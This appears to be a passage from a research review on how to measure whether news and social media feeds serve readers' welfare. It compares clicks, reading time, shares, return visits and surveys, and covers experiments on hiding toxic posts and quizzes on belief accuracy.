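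In the summer of 2022, the researchers recruited 742 people who used social media on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension. For the first two weeks, the extension only recorded what they saw and did. For the next six weeks, it also hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for a randomly chosen half of them. It hid an item if a language model predicted that more than three in ten people would call it toxic. This removed about 7% of the content the platforms would otherwise have shown, and the extension worked so fast that users would rarely have noticed.

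An index of nine kinds of engagement across Facebook, YouTube and Twitter fell by 0.054 SD, a small effect. Under a stricter calculation that allows for each person's days resembling one another, this result was significant only at the 10% level. Time on Facebook dropped by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%, and time on YouTube by 0.6 minutes, while the change on Twitter was too small to distinguish from zero. People also saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook.

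When hostile posts were hidden, users opened 24% fewer comment sections on Facebook and 13% fewer on Twitter, but there was no clear drop in likes and posts across the platforms. Hostile posts seem to have held people's attention by drawing them in to watch arguments they didn't want to endorse.

However, participants did not gain much free time. The researchers estimate that they spent about 2.3 fewer minutes a day on the three platforms and 1.8 more on other sites, mostly other social media such as Reddit. If most of the time saved on one feed goes to another, the benefit depends on what the other feed shows.

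The final survey showed no detectable change in participants' well-being, but only 384 participants could be matched to it, too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction. The researchers therefore estimated welfare separately, in an online experiment with 4,120 Americans. Participants practised transcribing social media posts. Some saw one post that was hateful or contained a profane insult, while others saw a milder version of it. Everyone could click to read the comments, though doing so earned them nothing. They then stated the lowest payment they would accept for transcribing 100 more posts.

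The hateful post raised the share of people who opened the comments by 9.4 percentage points, from a base of roughly a third. It also raised the average asking price by $0.62, on an average of $13.61. People were more curious about the post and wanted more money to read others like it, as the two-selves model predicts for content with a strong pull and little value. The profane insult had no effect on the asking price, and participants found it more entertaining than the polite version.

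This is suggestive evidence at best. The difference in asking price was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out participants from a pilot study, or counted only those who passed every comprehension check. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised the paper in May 2026, they kept the curiosity finding in the abstract but dropped the statement that engagement and welfare are not necessarily aligned.

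### A second experiment points the other way

A later experiment by an overlapping team found that hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression. For *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and analysed 664 people who answered standard questionnaires on both conditions. They saw reasons why hiding the posts could either improve or worsen symptoms. Symptoms rose by 0.15 SD compared with the control group, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. The researchers estimated the loss in quality of life at about $158 per person.

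One control group had a similar share of posts hidden at random, and its symptoms did not change, so gaps in the feed are an unlikely explanation. Loneliness is a more likely one, since it rose by 0.34 SD and symptoms worsened more among people whose feeds contained many posts from peers. Heavy users of Reddit, which is organised around topics more than friendships, were barely affected.

Symptoms rose among both Democrats and Republicans but hardly at all among independents, and most among people who saw the opposing party as evil, threatening or less than human. Most of the hidden political posts with a recognisable leaning came from the user's own side. An angry post about the other party may be unpleasant to read, but people may still learn from it what their friends care about, so hiding it removes both the unpleasantness and the information.

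There are reasons to be careful with this finding too. The effect is larger than the improvement of 0.04 to 0.09 SD that people got from leaving Facebook or Instagram, which is surprising for a filter that worked only on desktop computers. Fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled entered the main analysis, although dropout was unrelated to which group they were in. The main survey in the first wave left out the questions on loneliness. But symptoms rose by similar amounts in both waves, one during the 2024 election campaign and one after it, and were still higher twelve weeks after the start.

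The two field experiments suggest that hiding toxic posts may reduce both engagement and readers' welfare. If so, engagement was a better guide to welfare in this case than the intuition that hostile posts must be bad for the people who read them. This inference is tentative because the two studies used different samples and the second did not measure engagement. It also leaves out harm to other people, such as the minorities whom hateful posts target. Even so, a tester who builds a welfare feed by removing unpleasant content should measure whether its readers benefit instead of assuming that they will.

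### When the two aims agree

In the two-selves model, engagement is a good guide to welfare when no item has much pull and all items have about the same value. Kleinberg and colleagues calculate how much a reader can lose in that case. Suppose an item's pull, p, is never above 0.05, every available feed has an average value within 0.02 of 1.5, and the best feed for the reader gives sessions of 10 items. If the most engaging feed is chosen instead, the reader loses at most about 0.48 of a utility of roughly 5. A specialist newsletter might come close to these conditions. A general feed that mixes budget reports with celebrity divorces will not, because its items differ too much in value.

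Engagement and welfare can also rise together up to a point. Gripping stories are often good stories, so suppose that v rises with p, from 1.5 at p = 0 to 1.7 at p = 0.5, and continues at the same rate. With q still at 0.9, utility increases from 5 to 6 as p rises to 0.5, while sessions grow from 10 items to 11. Above p = 0.5, utility falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and sessions last nearly 19 items. A team optimizing for engagement would help readers at first and then harm them, and its session data would not show when the change occurred.

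Retention is usually a better sign of welfare than clicks are, partly because readers may stop visiting when the feed gets worse for them. Take two readers of the original feed, one with W = 1 and a busier one with W = 1.2. At p = 0 both visit and see 10 items each. At p = 0.8 the first sees 14 items, but the second would lose by visiting and stays away. The average session has grown by 40%, but total use has fallen by 30%. A platform that tracks both visitor numbers and session length will notice the problem. Retention reveals this problem only for readers who have something better to do and can tell that the feed is wasting their time.

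A platform with a long horizon may have other reasons to serve its readers well. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a platform that doesn't know at first what each person likes. Showing everyone popular items keeps engagement up but reveals little about individual tastes. Mixing in niche items lets the platform discover what a person values highly, and if it gives enough weight to the future, both engagement and utility end up close to the best possible. The model does not deal with impulsive readers.

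A system that predicts engagement uses the same tools to find useful items and harmful ones. Kalra (2024) ran an experiment with 5 million users of an Indian video platform similar to TikTok, in which some users got random posts instead of personalised ones. Their exposure to posts hostile to minorities fell by 27%, but their use of the platform fell by 35%. Random selection also removes whatever people had come for, so the drop in use is weak evidence of how much of the platform's appeal came from hostility.

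### Misreading readers or profiting from them

In the two-selves model, the platform tries to serve its readers but mistakes what they do for what they want. A real platform might instead know that its feed wastes people's time and keep it because it makes money. The mistake and the profit motive would produce the same feed, but they call for different remedies.

A platform that misreads its readers needs better information, which it could get by asking them how long they had wanted to stay. In the example with p = 0.8, a reader wants 10 items and sees 14, and the platform can infer p from the four unwanted items. The platform could also compare satisfaction after short and long visits, or insert reminders to take a break and see who leaves.

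Such remedies can backfire if the platform misdiagnoses the problem. Suppose the platform replaces one item in ten with a break that takes as long as an item, has no value or pull, and leaves the reader's interest unchanged. On the feed with p = 0.8, utility rises from 1 to about 1.3. On the feed with p = 0, where readers were already leaving when they wanted to, utility falls from 5 to about 3.9.

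Better information won't help if the platform profits from the problem. *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski) shows that a platform funded by advertising can gain from content that harms its users if it makes them spend more time there. The incentive disappears if users pay a subscription, because harmful content makes them less willing to pay. In the earlier example, raising p from 0 to 0.8 increases revenue by 40% if advertisers pay for each item seen, but if readers pay for the visit, the most they would pay falls from 5 to 1.

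The argument for subscriptions holds only without network effects, the extra value a service has because other people use it. On a social platform, someone whose friends are all there may pay even if the feed is bad. The argument is stronger for newspapers, but selling subscriptions doesn't guarantee a feed ranked for readers' welfare. Aftenposten sells subscriptions and still based three quarters of its automatic score on clicks, though it seems to have done so more because it had the data than to exploit its readers.

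Competition may not solve the problem either. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models a dominant platform and a weaker rival that compete for users, some of whom ignore the harm that content does to them. In the model, competition never produces the best outcome for users, and users leaving the dominant platform can cause both platforms to show more harmful content. Making people more aware of the harm improves both feeds but may increase the dominant platform's market share. How much this matters depends on how many people are affected. *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that up to 60% of social media users have problems with self-control.

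Other proposals would make harmful content harder to spread. In Lee and Sundaram (2026), *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks*, users bid for space in their followers' feeds, and a tax leaves those who post misinformation or abuse with less to bid. So far the scheme exists only in simulations.

When a platform learns that a change lengthens visits but leaves readers worse off, its response can help show which cause is at work. If it reverses the change, it had probably misread its readers. If it keeps the change, ignorance no longer explains the harm. In that case, a successful test of a welfare feed won't be enough to get the platform to adopt it, unless the feed can earn as much or a regulator requires it.

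## Comparing clicks, reading time and what readers say

A platform that measures only how long readers stay cannot tell whether a change left them worse off. The usual measures, from most behavioural to most reflective, are clicks, reading time, shares, return visits, and surveys about one item, a session or the whole platform. Behavioural data is plentiful but hard to interpret. Survey answers are easier to interpret, but platforms get few of them, and answers to broader questions change less when the ranking changes.

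### Clicks, and headlines that need no click

A click shows that a headline made someone want to open an article, but not whether they read it or were glad they did. According to Holzleitner and colleagues, researchers at the Japanese news app studied its logs before testing the high-quality feed. They found that low-quality articles often drew many clicks, but people finished them less often than high-quality ones.

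A missing click is just as hard to interpret. Higley and colleagues point out that many newsletter readers read only the headlines. Someone who sees "Council approves school budget" may have learnt all they wanted to know. Ranking the newsletter by clicks would demote that headline in favour of one that leaves out the outcome, and readers would then have to open an article to find out what happened.

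A fall in activity can be a good sign. Aftenposten tested personalised ranking for 34 days with about 58,000 subscribers, and the analysis covered articles that the algorithm had placed on the mobile front page.

| Measure | Standard ranking | Personalised ranking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed articles that readers opened | 52.4% | 60.1% | +14.6% |
| Articles displayed per reader | 22.5 | 19.8 | −11.7% |
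| Articles opened per reader | 11.8 | 11.9 | +1.2% |
| Clicks that readers abandoned | 1.5% | 1.5% | none |
| Time on an opened article | 103 seconds | 105 seconds | +1.7% |

The click-through rate rose mainly because readers scrolled past fewer articles. If they had seen as many as before, the extra clicks would have raised the rate only from 52.4% to 53.1%. Subscribers seem to have found as much to read with less searching. The number of articles displayed fell by 12%, which a team would have recorded as a loss if it judged the feed by that measure, as a company that sells advertising between articles might.

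Clickbait could also raise the click-through rate, but then more people should have left an article within five seconds or before reading a tenth of it, and they did not. Aftenposten never asked subscribers whether the new page served them better, so "less searching" remains an interpretation. The most active readers saw 19% fewer articles a day, while the least active saw 4% fewer. A randomly chosen subscriber from the personalised group had only slightly more than a 50% chance of having seen fewer articles than a randomly chosen subscriber from the other group.

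### Reading time

Reading time filters out clicks that people immediately regret. According to Cunningham and colleagues, participants in the 2024 platform workshop generally found that longer and more effortful actions, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking an item, were better predictors of whether someone would keep using a service than quick actions were.

Reading still takes time that readers could spend on other things, and in the two-selves model, padding and pull lengthen a visit just as better content does. Dividing reading time by article length corrects for longer articles taking longer to read, but a page left open but unread still counts as close reading. At Aftenposten, readers got through about 49% of an opened article under either ranking, so reading time and depth offer little evidence that the personalised articles were better or worse once opened.

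### Shares, likes and replies

Sharing takes more deliberation than clicking, but it also rewards hostility. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found that people shared posts about political opponents roughly twice as often as posts about the poster's own side.

A later study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests that shares are not a poor guide to what people value. In autumn 2024, the researchers asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. They used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, and correlated these with each person's own values. A correlation of 1 would mean that the values ranked in the same order, and −1 that they ranked in the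 opposite order.

People's values moderately matched the posts from accounts they followed (0.30) but did not match the values that X's algorithm promoted among those posts (−0.15). A second, preregistered study found a similar mismatch for Democrats but a slight match for Republicans.

| What people did with a post | Match with Democrats' values | Match with Republicans' values |
|---|---|---|
| Reposted it | 0.41 | 0.28 |
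| Liked it | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replied to it | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues found that reposts and likes fitted people's stated values but replies did not, probably because people often reply in order to object. X's 2023 weights counted a predicted reply 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so a user who argued with a post could expect to see more posts like it. The finding about replies is fragile, though, because only about 65 (6.8%) of the 961 actions recorded from 149 people were replies.

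The two studies are compatible, because a person who shares an attack on the other party may believe what it says. A share is fair evidence that someone endorses a post, but poor evidence that the post is accurate or makes anyone feel better.

### Return visits

Return visits come closest to what executives want, but engineers can rarely rank by them directly. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) explains that returns are infrequent, come late, and are only partly due to any one recommendation. Its researchers therefore looked for behaviour within a session that predicts a later return. The relationship between several shallow signals and later returns changed sign once the researchers accounted for how many items a person had seen. Saving items and engaging deeply with varied content still predicted returns.

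Clicks can mislead anyone who uses them as a stand-in for loyalty. Heavy users of a service see more, click more and return more, so clicks will predict returns even if no click ever made anyone come back. News readers also return because of events such as elections and storms. A tester can remove both problems by assigning readers to feeds at random and comparing their returns over the same weeks, but this takes months and doesn't reveal why people came back.

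### Asking about one item

With an item-level survey, a platform can ask readers directly about the individual items it has to rank. It can also survey a random sample of readers, whereas most likes and comments come from a small minority of users.

The first difficulty with surveys is getting enough answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Viewers see the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" in a small box under the video and can answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. To avoid annoying people, Kuaishou shows the box on only about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of viewers who see it respond. At most one in 10,000 views therefore produces an answer, so collecting 50 answers about a single item would take at least half a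 million views, which a local news story may never get.

The timing of the question also affects who answers. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched a video for seven seconds or reached its halfway point, so that people judge something they have seen. This leaves out people who disliked a video enough to swipe away after two seconds.

Li and colleagues checked the survey answers against behaviour and found that people were more active than usual on videos they called satisfying and less active on those they called dissatisfying. This makes it unlikely that people were tapping at random. The comparison can't show that the survey corrects the errors in behavioural data, because a survey with the same errors would also pass.

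The second difficulty is wording. Workshop participants often got very different answers when they asked whether a post angered the reader and whether it would anger other people, or whether the reader liked it and whether it was good for the world. Questions can also be too easy to agree with. On a five-point scale, it is hard to get answers other than 4 or 5, and asking whether a post was "worth your time" barely separates decent posts from excellent ones because both qualify. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

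Companies can exploit this sensitivity. Several platforms tried different wordings until they found questions whose answers matched their existing quality scores. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a platform can use an innocuous question found this way to justify a more controversial decision to demote certain posts. Because the question was chosen to match the quality scores, the answers are not independent evidence that the scores were right. A tester should ask to see the wordings that a platform tried and dropped.

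Because answers are so rare, a platform has to predict the missing ones. One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with the actual answers, although some models did better. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.2 means the model picks the item a reader would rate higher in about 56% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy also differs by subject, so a model that works for cat videos may fail on politics.

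Weak predictions can still improve a feed when there are many posts to choose from. If a platform shows the ten posts with the highest predicted answers out of 1,700 candidates, those ten would score about 0.56 SD above the average candidate, under the same bell-curve assumption. If it knew every answer but had to choose ten from only 20 posts, they would score about 0.77 SD above the average. The 0.56 figure is optimistic because it assumes that the model is as accurate for extreme posts as for ordinary ones. Still, the benefit of having many candidates helps to explain how a Facebook test in 2020 cut views of misinformation by 12% in 15 days by using predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts.

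### What Twitter users said they wanted

The most direct comparison of an engagement feed with readers' own judgments is *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, some of whom took part more than once, for 1,730 sessions in all. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and covered the page so the person couldn't see them yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed.

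Participants then judged the tweets one by one, in random order and without being told which list each came from. They said how the author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter ("no", "indifferent" or "yes"). If a tweet was political, they also answered questions about its leaning and hostility. The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the newest ones, in standard deviations.

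| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wanted to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking made the feed much angrier, but users wanted the tweets it chose only slightly more than the newest ones. For political tweets, the part of the feed closest to news, they preferred the newest. The differences look smaller as raw percentages than in standard deviations. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, reports that 62% of the algorithm's political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest ones, and 46% attacked the opposing side, compared with 38%.

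Readers also felt sadder (0.09 SD) and more anxious (0.12 SD) after tweets chosen by the algorithm, but happier too (0.12 SD). The researchers had predicted less negative feeling because they expected a platform that tests for retention to learn to please people. Political tweets chosen by the algorithm lowered readers' opinion of the other side by 0.17 SD. The language model GPT-4's ratings of the tweets' content showed the same pattern, so the result for expressed anger does not depend on how participants read other people's moods.

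The researchers then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and kept the ten highest-scoring of each person's roughly 20 tweets. Compared with the engagement feed, it had less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side, including those that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. A feed that follows readers' stated preferences might well hide a fair court report from supporters of the losing side.

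When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, the feed met people's preferences just as well, contained far fewer attacks, and no longer favoured the reader's own side. Ties are common because there are only three possible answers, so a designer can use them to pursue a second aim without meeting readers' preferences any less well.

The simulation makes ranking by stated preferences look better than it would on a real platform in one way, because the researchers chose tweets using people's actual answers, which a platform would have to predict. But it may also understate how well such a ranking could work. About half of the 20 tweets came from the engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side for people to say yes to. The question was also ambiguous, because "tweets like this" could refer to the author, the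 topic or the tone. And in a half-hour survey people have to weigh each tweet, which they don't normally do while scrolling.

These results describe Twitter's algorithm in February 2023, before the company published its ranking code or changed its name to X. It has since replaced both the models and the weights. Data from Epstein and colleagues suggest that a gap between ranking and stated values persisted in late 2024, but they too predate the weights X published in August 2026. The finding most likely to remain useful is the split between political and other tweets, because it is a reason not to average survey answers over a whole feed.

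### Why satisfaction scores barely move

A session survey asks about a visit instead of an item. One YouTube version asks what people have noticed on their homepage that day, with options such as too many clickbait videos and too few new topics. This can reveal faults that no single item has, such as repetition. Some platforms ask the question at the start of the next session, which leaves out anyone too annoyed to return. The POPROX newsletter sends subscribers a short weekly survey, sometimes about one issue and sometimes about the whole week. Higley and colleagues report very low participation, even though they use only one question per topic.

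Answers to user-level questions, such as how satisfied someone is with the platform, hardly change when the ranking does, although they should be the best evidence because the reader weighs everything that matters to them. When Facebook reorganised its feed in 2018 around "meaningful social interactions", chiefly exchanges between friends and family, the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5% compared with a holdout group. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months. An internal document described such measures of sentiment as often too noisy to guide everyday decisions.

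One reason is dilution, as with life satisfaction. People who rate Facebook are also rating its advertisements, groups and reputation. Another reason is that a change may affect only a few readers. If it improves satisfaction by 0.2 SD for one reader in ten and does nothing for the rest, the average rises by 0.02 SD. A tester needs about 39,000 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level.

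Noise in the answers also makes improvements harder to detect. Suppose people answer the same question twice, a week apart, and their answers correlate at only 0.5 although nothing has changed. Half of the variance between people is then noise, and a true improvement of 0.03 SD will look like one of 0.02 SD. Averaging the answers to several questions reduces the noise, but fewer people finish a longer survey.

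An unchanged satisfaction score is weak evidence that a feed makes no difference, partly because publishers adapt to a platform's ranking. The articles they write in response also reach the holdout group, so comparing the groups misses that part of the effect. Narrower survey questions can detect changes that general ones miss. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of unfavourable comparisons with other people fell by 2%, while general well-being did not change. Cunningham and colleagues quote one platform's advice that "a narrow scope works", and another platform suggested session surveys as a middle course.

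### Stated interests against clicks in a news app

Many news apps ask new readers to pick the topics they like, which is an easy way to collect stated preferences. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) compared those choices with what people were recommended and what they opened. The audit covered 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks on a mobile news app from January to June 2026.

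Users' stated interests matched the category they clicked most only about 16 percentage points more often than expected by chance. Among the 698 users with enough data, 77% had listed the category they went on to click most. When Park gave each user someone else's list at random, the figure was still 62%, because many people list and click on the same popular categories.

A stricter measure divides the number of categories that two lists share by the number that appear on either list. If someone lists politics, business and science but mostly clicks on politics, sport and celebrities, the lists share one category out of five, for a score of 0.2. The average user scored 0.23, against 0.16 with shuffled lists. Stated interests matched people's main interest fairly well but the rest of their reading poorly.

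Recommendations explained even less. Of the 11,440 clicks that had a recommendation list from the same day, 11.3% were on an article in that list, compared with 9.1% expected by chance. The app's headline sections supplied 65% of clicks. The logs don't show whether readers saw a recommended article at all, or whether they saw it before clicking on it. An editor who used only the recommendation logs to judge what readers see would miss most of the app.

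Part of the apparent mismatch arose because users had few clicks. The recommended articles covered a much wider mix of categories than the clicked ones, but each user had far more recommendations than clicks, and two clicks can't cover more than two categories. To correct for this, Park randomly sampled as many of each user's recommendations as they had clicks. On a standard measure of variety, the gap then shrank from 0.29 to 0.03 among people with at least five clicks, and nearly vanished among those with ten or more. On a different measure, clicks were still more concentrated in a few categories, so some of the narrowing was real. Users whose clicks departed most from their stated interests also had fewer clicks, with a median of two, compared with eight for those whose clicks departed least.

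A study that selects people because their measures disagree can't show how common the disagreement is. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who wanted reliable news but engaged with unreliable posts on a mock feed. They excluded four people who showed no such gap. That suits their aim of learning how people explain the gap, and participants mostly blamed feeds that favour engagement over quality. However, in a single short survey, some people will show a gap by chance.

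### Disagreement or noise?

When clicks and survey answers rank stories differently, the two may be measuring different things, or one may be too noisy to rank anything. A tester can tell these apart by measuring each of them twice:

1. Take a set of stories and divide the readers who saw them into two random halves.
2. Correlate each measure with itself across the halves. If the stories with high click rates in one half also have them in the other, clicks are reliable. Do the same for the survey.
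3. Correlate clicks in one half with survey answers in the other, so that one reader's bad mood can't affect both.
4. Divide this correlation by the highest value that the noise allows, which is the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together.
5. Repeat the calculation on many random redraws of the stories to see how much the result varies, and do it separately for political news.

The result estimates how closely the measures would agree if neither contained noise. A value near 1 means they rank stories the same way. The table gives two invented cases with 200 stories each.

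| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of clicks | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Reliability of survey answers | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Correlation between clicks and survey | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Highest correlation that noise allows | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Estimated agreement without noise | 0.40 | 0.89 |

Both apps start with the same weak correlation of 0.24 between clicks and readers' answers. In app A, the estimate of 0.40 has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 either way, so clicks and answers do favour different stories. In app B, the estimate of 0.89 would mean that they agree almost perfectly, but it is too unreliable to show much because, with 200 stories, a reliability of 0.08 is indistinguishable from zero. App B needs about eight times as many answers per story to match app A's reliability. Until it has them, its data can't support the claim that readers don't want what they click on.

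Comparing two feeds requires the same caution. Suppose a new feed raises clicks by 2%, give or take 1%, and lowers the average survey answer by 0.05 SD, give or take 0.08. The survey result is compatible with a small improvement, so it doesn't yet show that the measures disagree. With four times as many answers, the margin would halve to 0.04. If the estimate stayed at −0.05, the tester could then conclude that the new feed lowers survey answers even though it raises clicks.

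## Measuring accuracy and negative feelings

Clicks and satisfaction surveys don't show whether readers' beliefs are accurate, and readers may not notice that a month of grim stories has made them more anxious. Testers who count accurate beliefs or negative feelings as part of welfare therefore need other measures. Some of these assess the stories in the feed, and others assess what readers believe and feel. The results can differ, because people can be badly informed even when their feed is full of true stories, and a sad story can leave its reader unmoved.

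### Rating what a feed shows

Exposure accuracy is the share of items in a feed that are true, or that come from reliable sources. Belief accuracy is how well readers' beliefs match the facts. Exposure accuracy is easier to measure because it doesn't require questioning readers.

The quickest method is to give every article its outlet's score from an organisation such as Media Bias/Fact Check. This can cover millions of items, but a careful report and a careless one from the same newspaper get the same score. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) calls Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings contested and centred on the English-speaking world, and uses them as one professional standard rather than the truth about any outlet.

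New and small outlets often have no rating, and language models are unreliable at rating them. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) gives examples from Llama 3.3, an open model released in late 2024. The model rated one site low because it could find no information about it. Media Bias/Fact Check also rates that site low, but the same reasoning would penalise any honest new newspaper. The model also gave the Witney Gazette, which has a high rating, a medium one, partly because of its narrow focus on local news. A feed ranked by such labels would demote local journalism.

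Fact-checks of individual items are more exact but slower. On X, users write Community Notes on posts they consider misleading, and X displays a note once enough raters with differing views find it helpful. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research finding that these notes mostly agreed with professional fact-checkers and that medical professionals judged 98% of the notes on COVID-19 vaccines accurate. But notes have usually appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement, and 91% of posts with a proposed note never display one, so a post without a note may still be false.

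Language models can check many more posts. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) checked 2,250 posts using one model to pick out factual claims, another to compare each claim with web search results, and a stronger one to handle the doubtful cases. The models found about two claims per post and labelled 72% of the posts false, 17% true and 7% uncertain; the rest made no factual claim. The researchers had chosen these posts for a study of Community Notes, so the 72% does not describe X as a whole. Because a post can contain both true and false claims, a tester also needs a rule for labelling mixed posts.

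In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a language model wrote 1,614 notes on X over three months, and raters across the political spectrum preferred them to the 1,332 notes people had written on the same tweets. But the raters were judging helpfulness, so to measure accuracy, a tester still has to compare a model's verdicts with those of experts. *Public Service Algorithm* (2025) set up such a comparison with 30 articles from public service media. That sample is so small that a model that agreed with the experts on 24 of them could have a true agreement rate of anywhere from about 63% to 90%.

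Labelling errors do the most damage when false items are rare. Suppose 2% of a feed is false, and a model catches 90% of the false items but also flags 5% of the true ones. It will flag 6.7% of the feed, and nearly three quarters of the flagged items will be true. If a new feed halves the share of false items to 1%, the flagged share falls only to 5.85%. An improvement of 50% then looks like one of 13%. A tester who has measured both error rates on a hand-checked sample can correct for them:

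True share of false items = (flagged share − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05)

This works only if the error rates are the same in both feeds, and they may differ if one feed carries more local or foreign news.

### Testing what readers believe

A tester has to ask readers what they believe, usually by showing them a mix of true and false headlines. Asking only about false headlines would reward a feed that makes people doubt everything. Researchers therefore calculate discernment, which is average belief in true headlines minus average belief in false ones.

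In this invented example, readers of four feeds each judge ten true and ten false headlines. The last column assumes that 2% of the stories in every feed are false.

| Feed | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Discernment | Stories in the feed judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 70.0% |
| A | 70% | 20% | 50 points | 70.2% |
| B | 60% | 15% | 45 points | 60.5% |
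| C | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 79.6% |

Feed A is a clear improvement. Feed B also raises discernment, but its readers now reject four true headlines in ten. Since nearly everything in the feed is true, they misjudge more of what they see than before. Readers of feed C now trust everything more, which leaves their discernment unchanged but makes them right more often about their own feed.

The last column isn't an ideal score either, because believing one false report about a medicine may do more harm than doubting ten true reports about football. Reporting belief in true headlines and belief in false headlines separately at least shows which of the two has changed.

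Measuring discernment also requires a quiz with the right answers. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), three language models rated the credibility of genuine information and machine-written narratives. On a seven-point scale, they rated the genuine items only 0.38 to 0.62 points higher. After auditing the narratives, the researchers warned against treating them as verified falsehoods, so the small gap doesn't necessarily show poor discernment. A quiz for readers needs the same audit before anyone takes it.

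Long quizzes tire people out. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people and found that accuracy declined after about 30 texts. At most 43 of them can have judged that many, so the threshold is only a rough guide.

### Why a cleaner feed may not inform anyone better

Removing most of the false stories from a feed can leave readers' beliefs visibly unchanged, because a small minority of users usually sees most of the false news. Suppose that out of 1,000 readers, 950 see no false stories in a month and 50 see 40 each. If a filter removes 90% of the false stories, each of the 50 sees 36 fewer. If they would have believed a quarter of those, the filter prevents nine false beliefs for each of the 50, or six if they pick up three of the nine elsewhere.

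Now suppose all 1,000 readers take a quiz with five false stories drawn from 200 in circulation. The 50 heavy viewers believe 0.15 fewer of the five on average. Averaged over all the readers, the drop is 0.0075 of a story, which no ordinary experiment would detect. A tester is more likely to detect the effect by identifying heavy viewers before the experiment starts and analysing them separately.

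Removing a false story also doesn't inform readers. If a holiday photograph replaces it, they avoid an error but learn no news.

Even a feed of true stories can mislead. *The Hidden Toll of Social Media News* (Pal, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites older research in which repeated exposure to television news, especially about violent crime, heightened people's sense of danger even where the threat was low. Each report could have been accurate. A quiz should therefore include questions about how common things are, such as whether burglaries in the reader's town have risen, as well as about single events.

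Quizzes can also miss what readers learned. Suppose a new feed teaches people five extra facts out of 500 that a quiz might cover. On a ten-question quiz, the average score will rise by a tenth of a question. If the standard deviation of scores is two questions, the effect is 0.05 SD, and a test needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Some field tests of re-ranked feeds have found no change in news knowledge. Readers in those tests may have learned nothing, or they may have learned facts that the quiz didn't cover.

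A quiz is fairer if it takes equal numbers of questions from the stories in each feed, plus some from an outside list of the period's main events. Drawing questions only from the new feed's stories would make that feed look better than it is.

### The emotion in a text and the emotion in its reader

Readers don't always feel the emotion that a post expresses. A report on hospital deaths may express no emotion but make readers sad, and a rival politician's furious post may amuse them. In Milli and colleagues' Twitter study, the algorithm increased the anger expressed in tweets more than it increased the anger readers felt.

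Software can label expressed emotion cheaply, but even people find it hard to recognise. Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, asked 1,101 people to submit social media posts they had written and say which emotions they had expressed. Other people then guessed the emotions in 1,440 of the posts. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, individual readers scored 0.47 against the writers' answers but 0.57 against one another's. Readers can agree on a label that the writer would reject, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are right. A trained model scored 0.51.

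Asking readers how they feel after each item measures their own reactions directly. In *Social Media News Headlines and Their Influence on Well-Being*, Mousoulidou, Taxitari and Christodoulou (2024) asked 306 people whether each of 40 headlines made them feel happiness, anger, sadness, fear or interest. Answers to such questions vary greatly from person to person.

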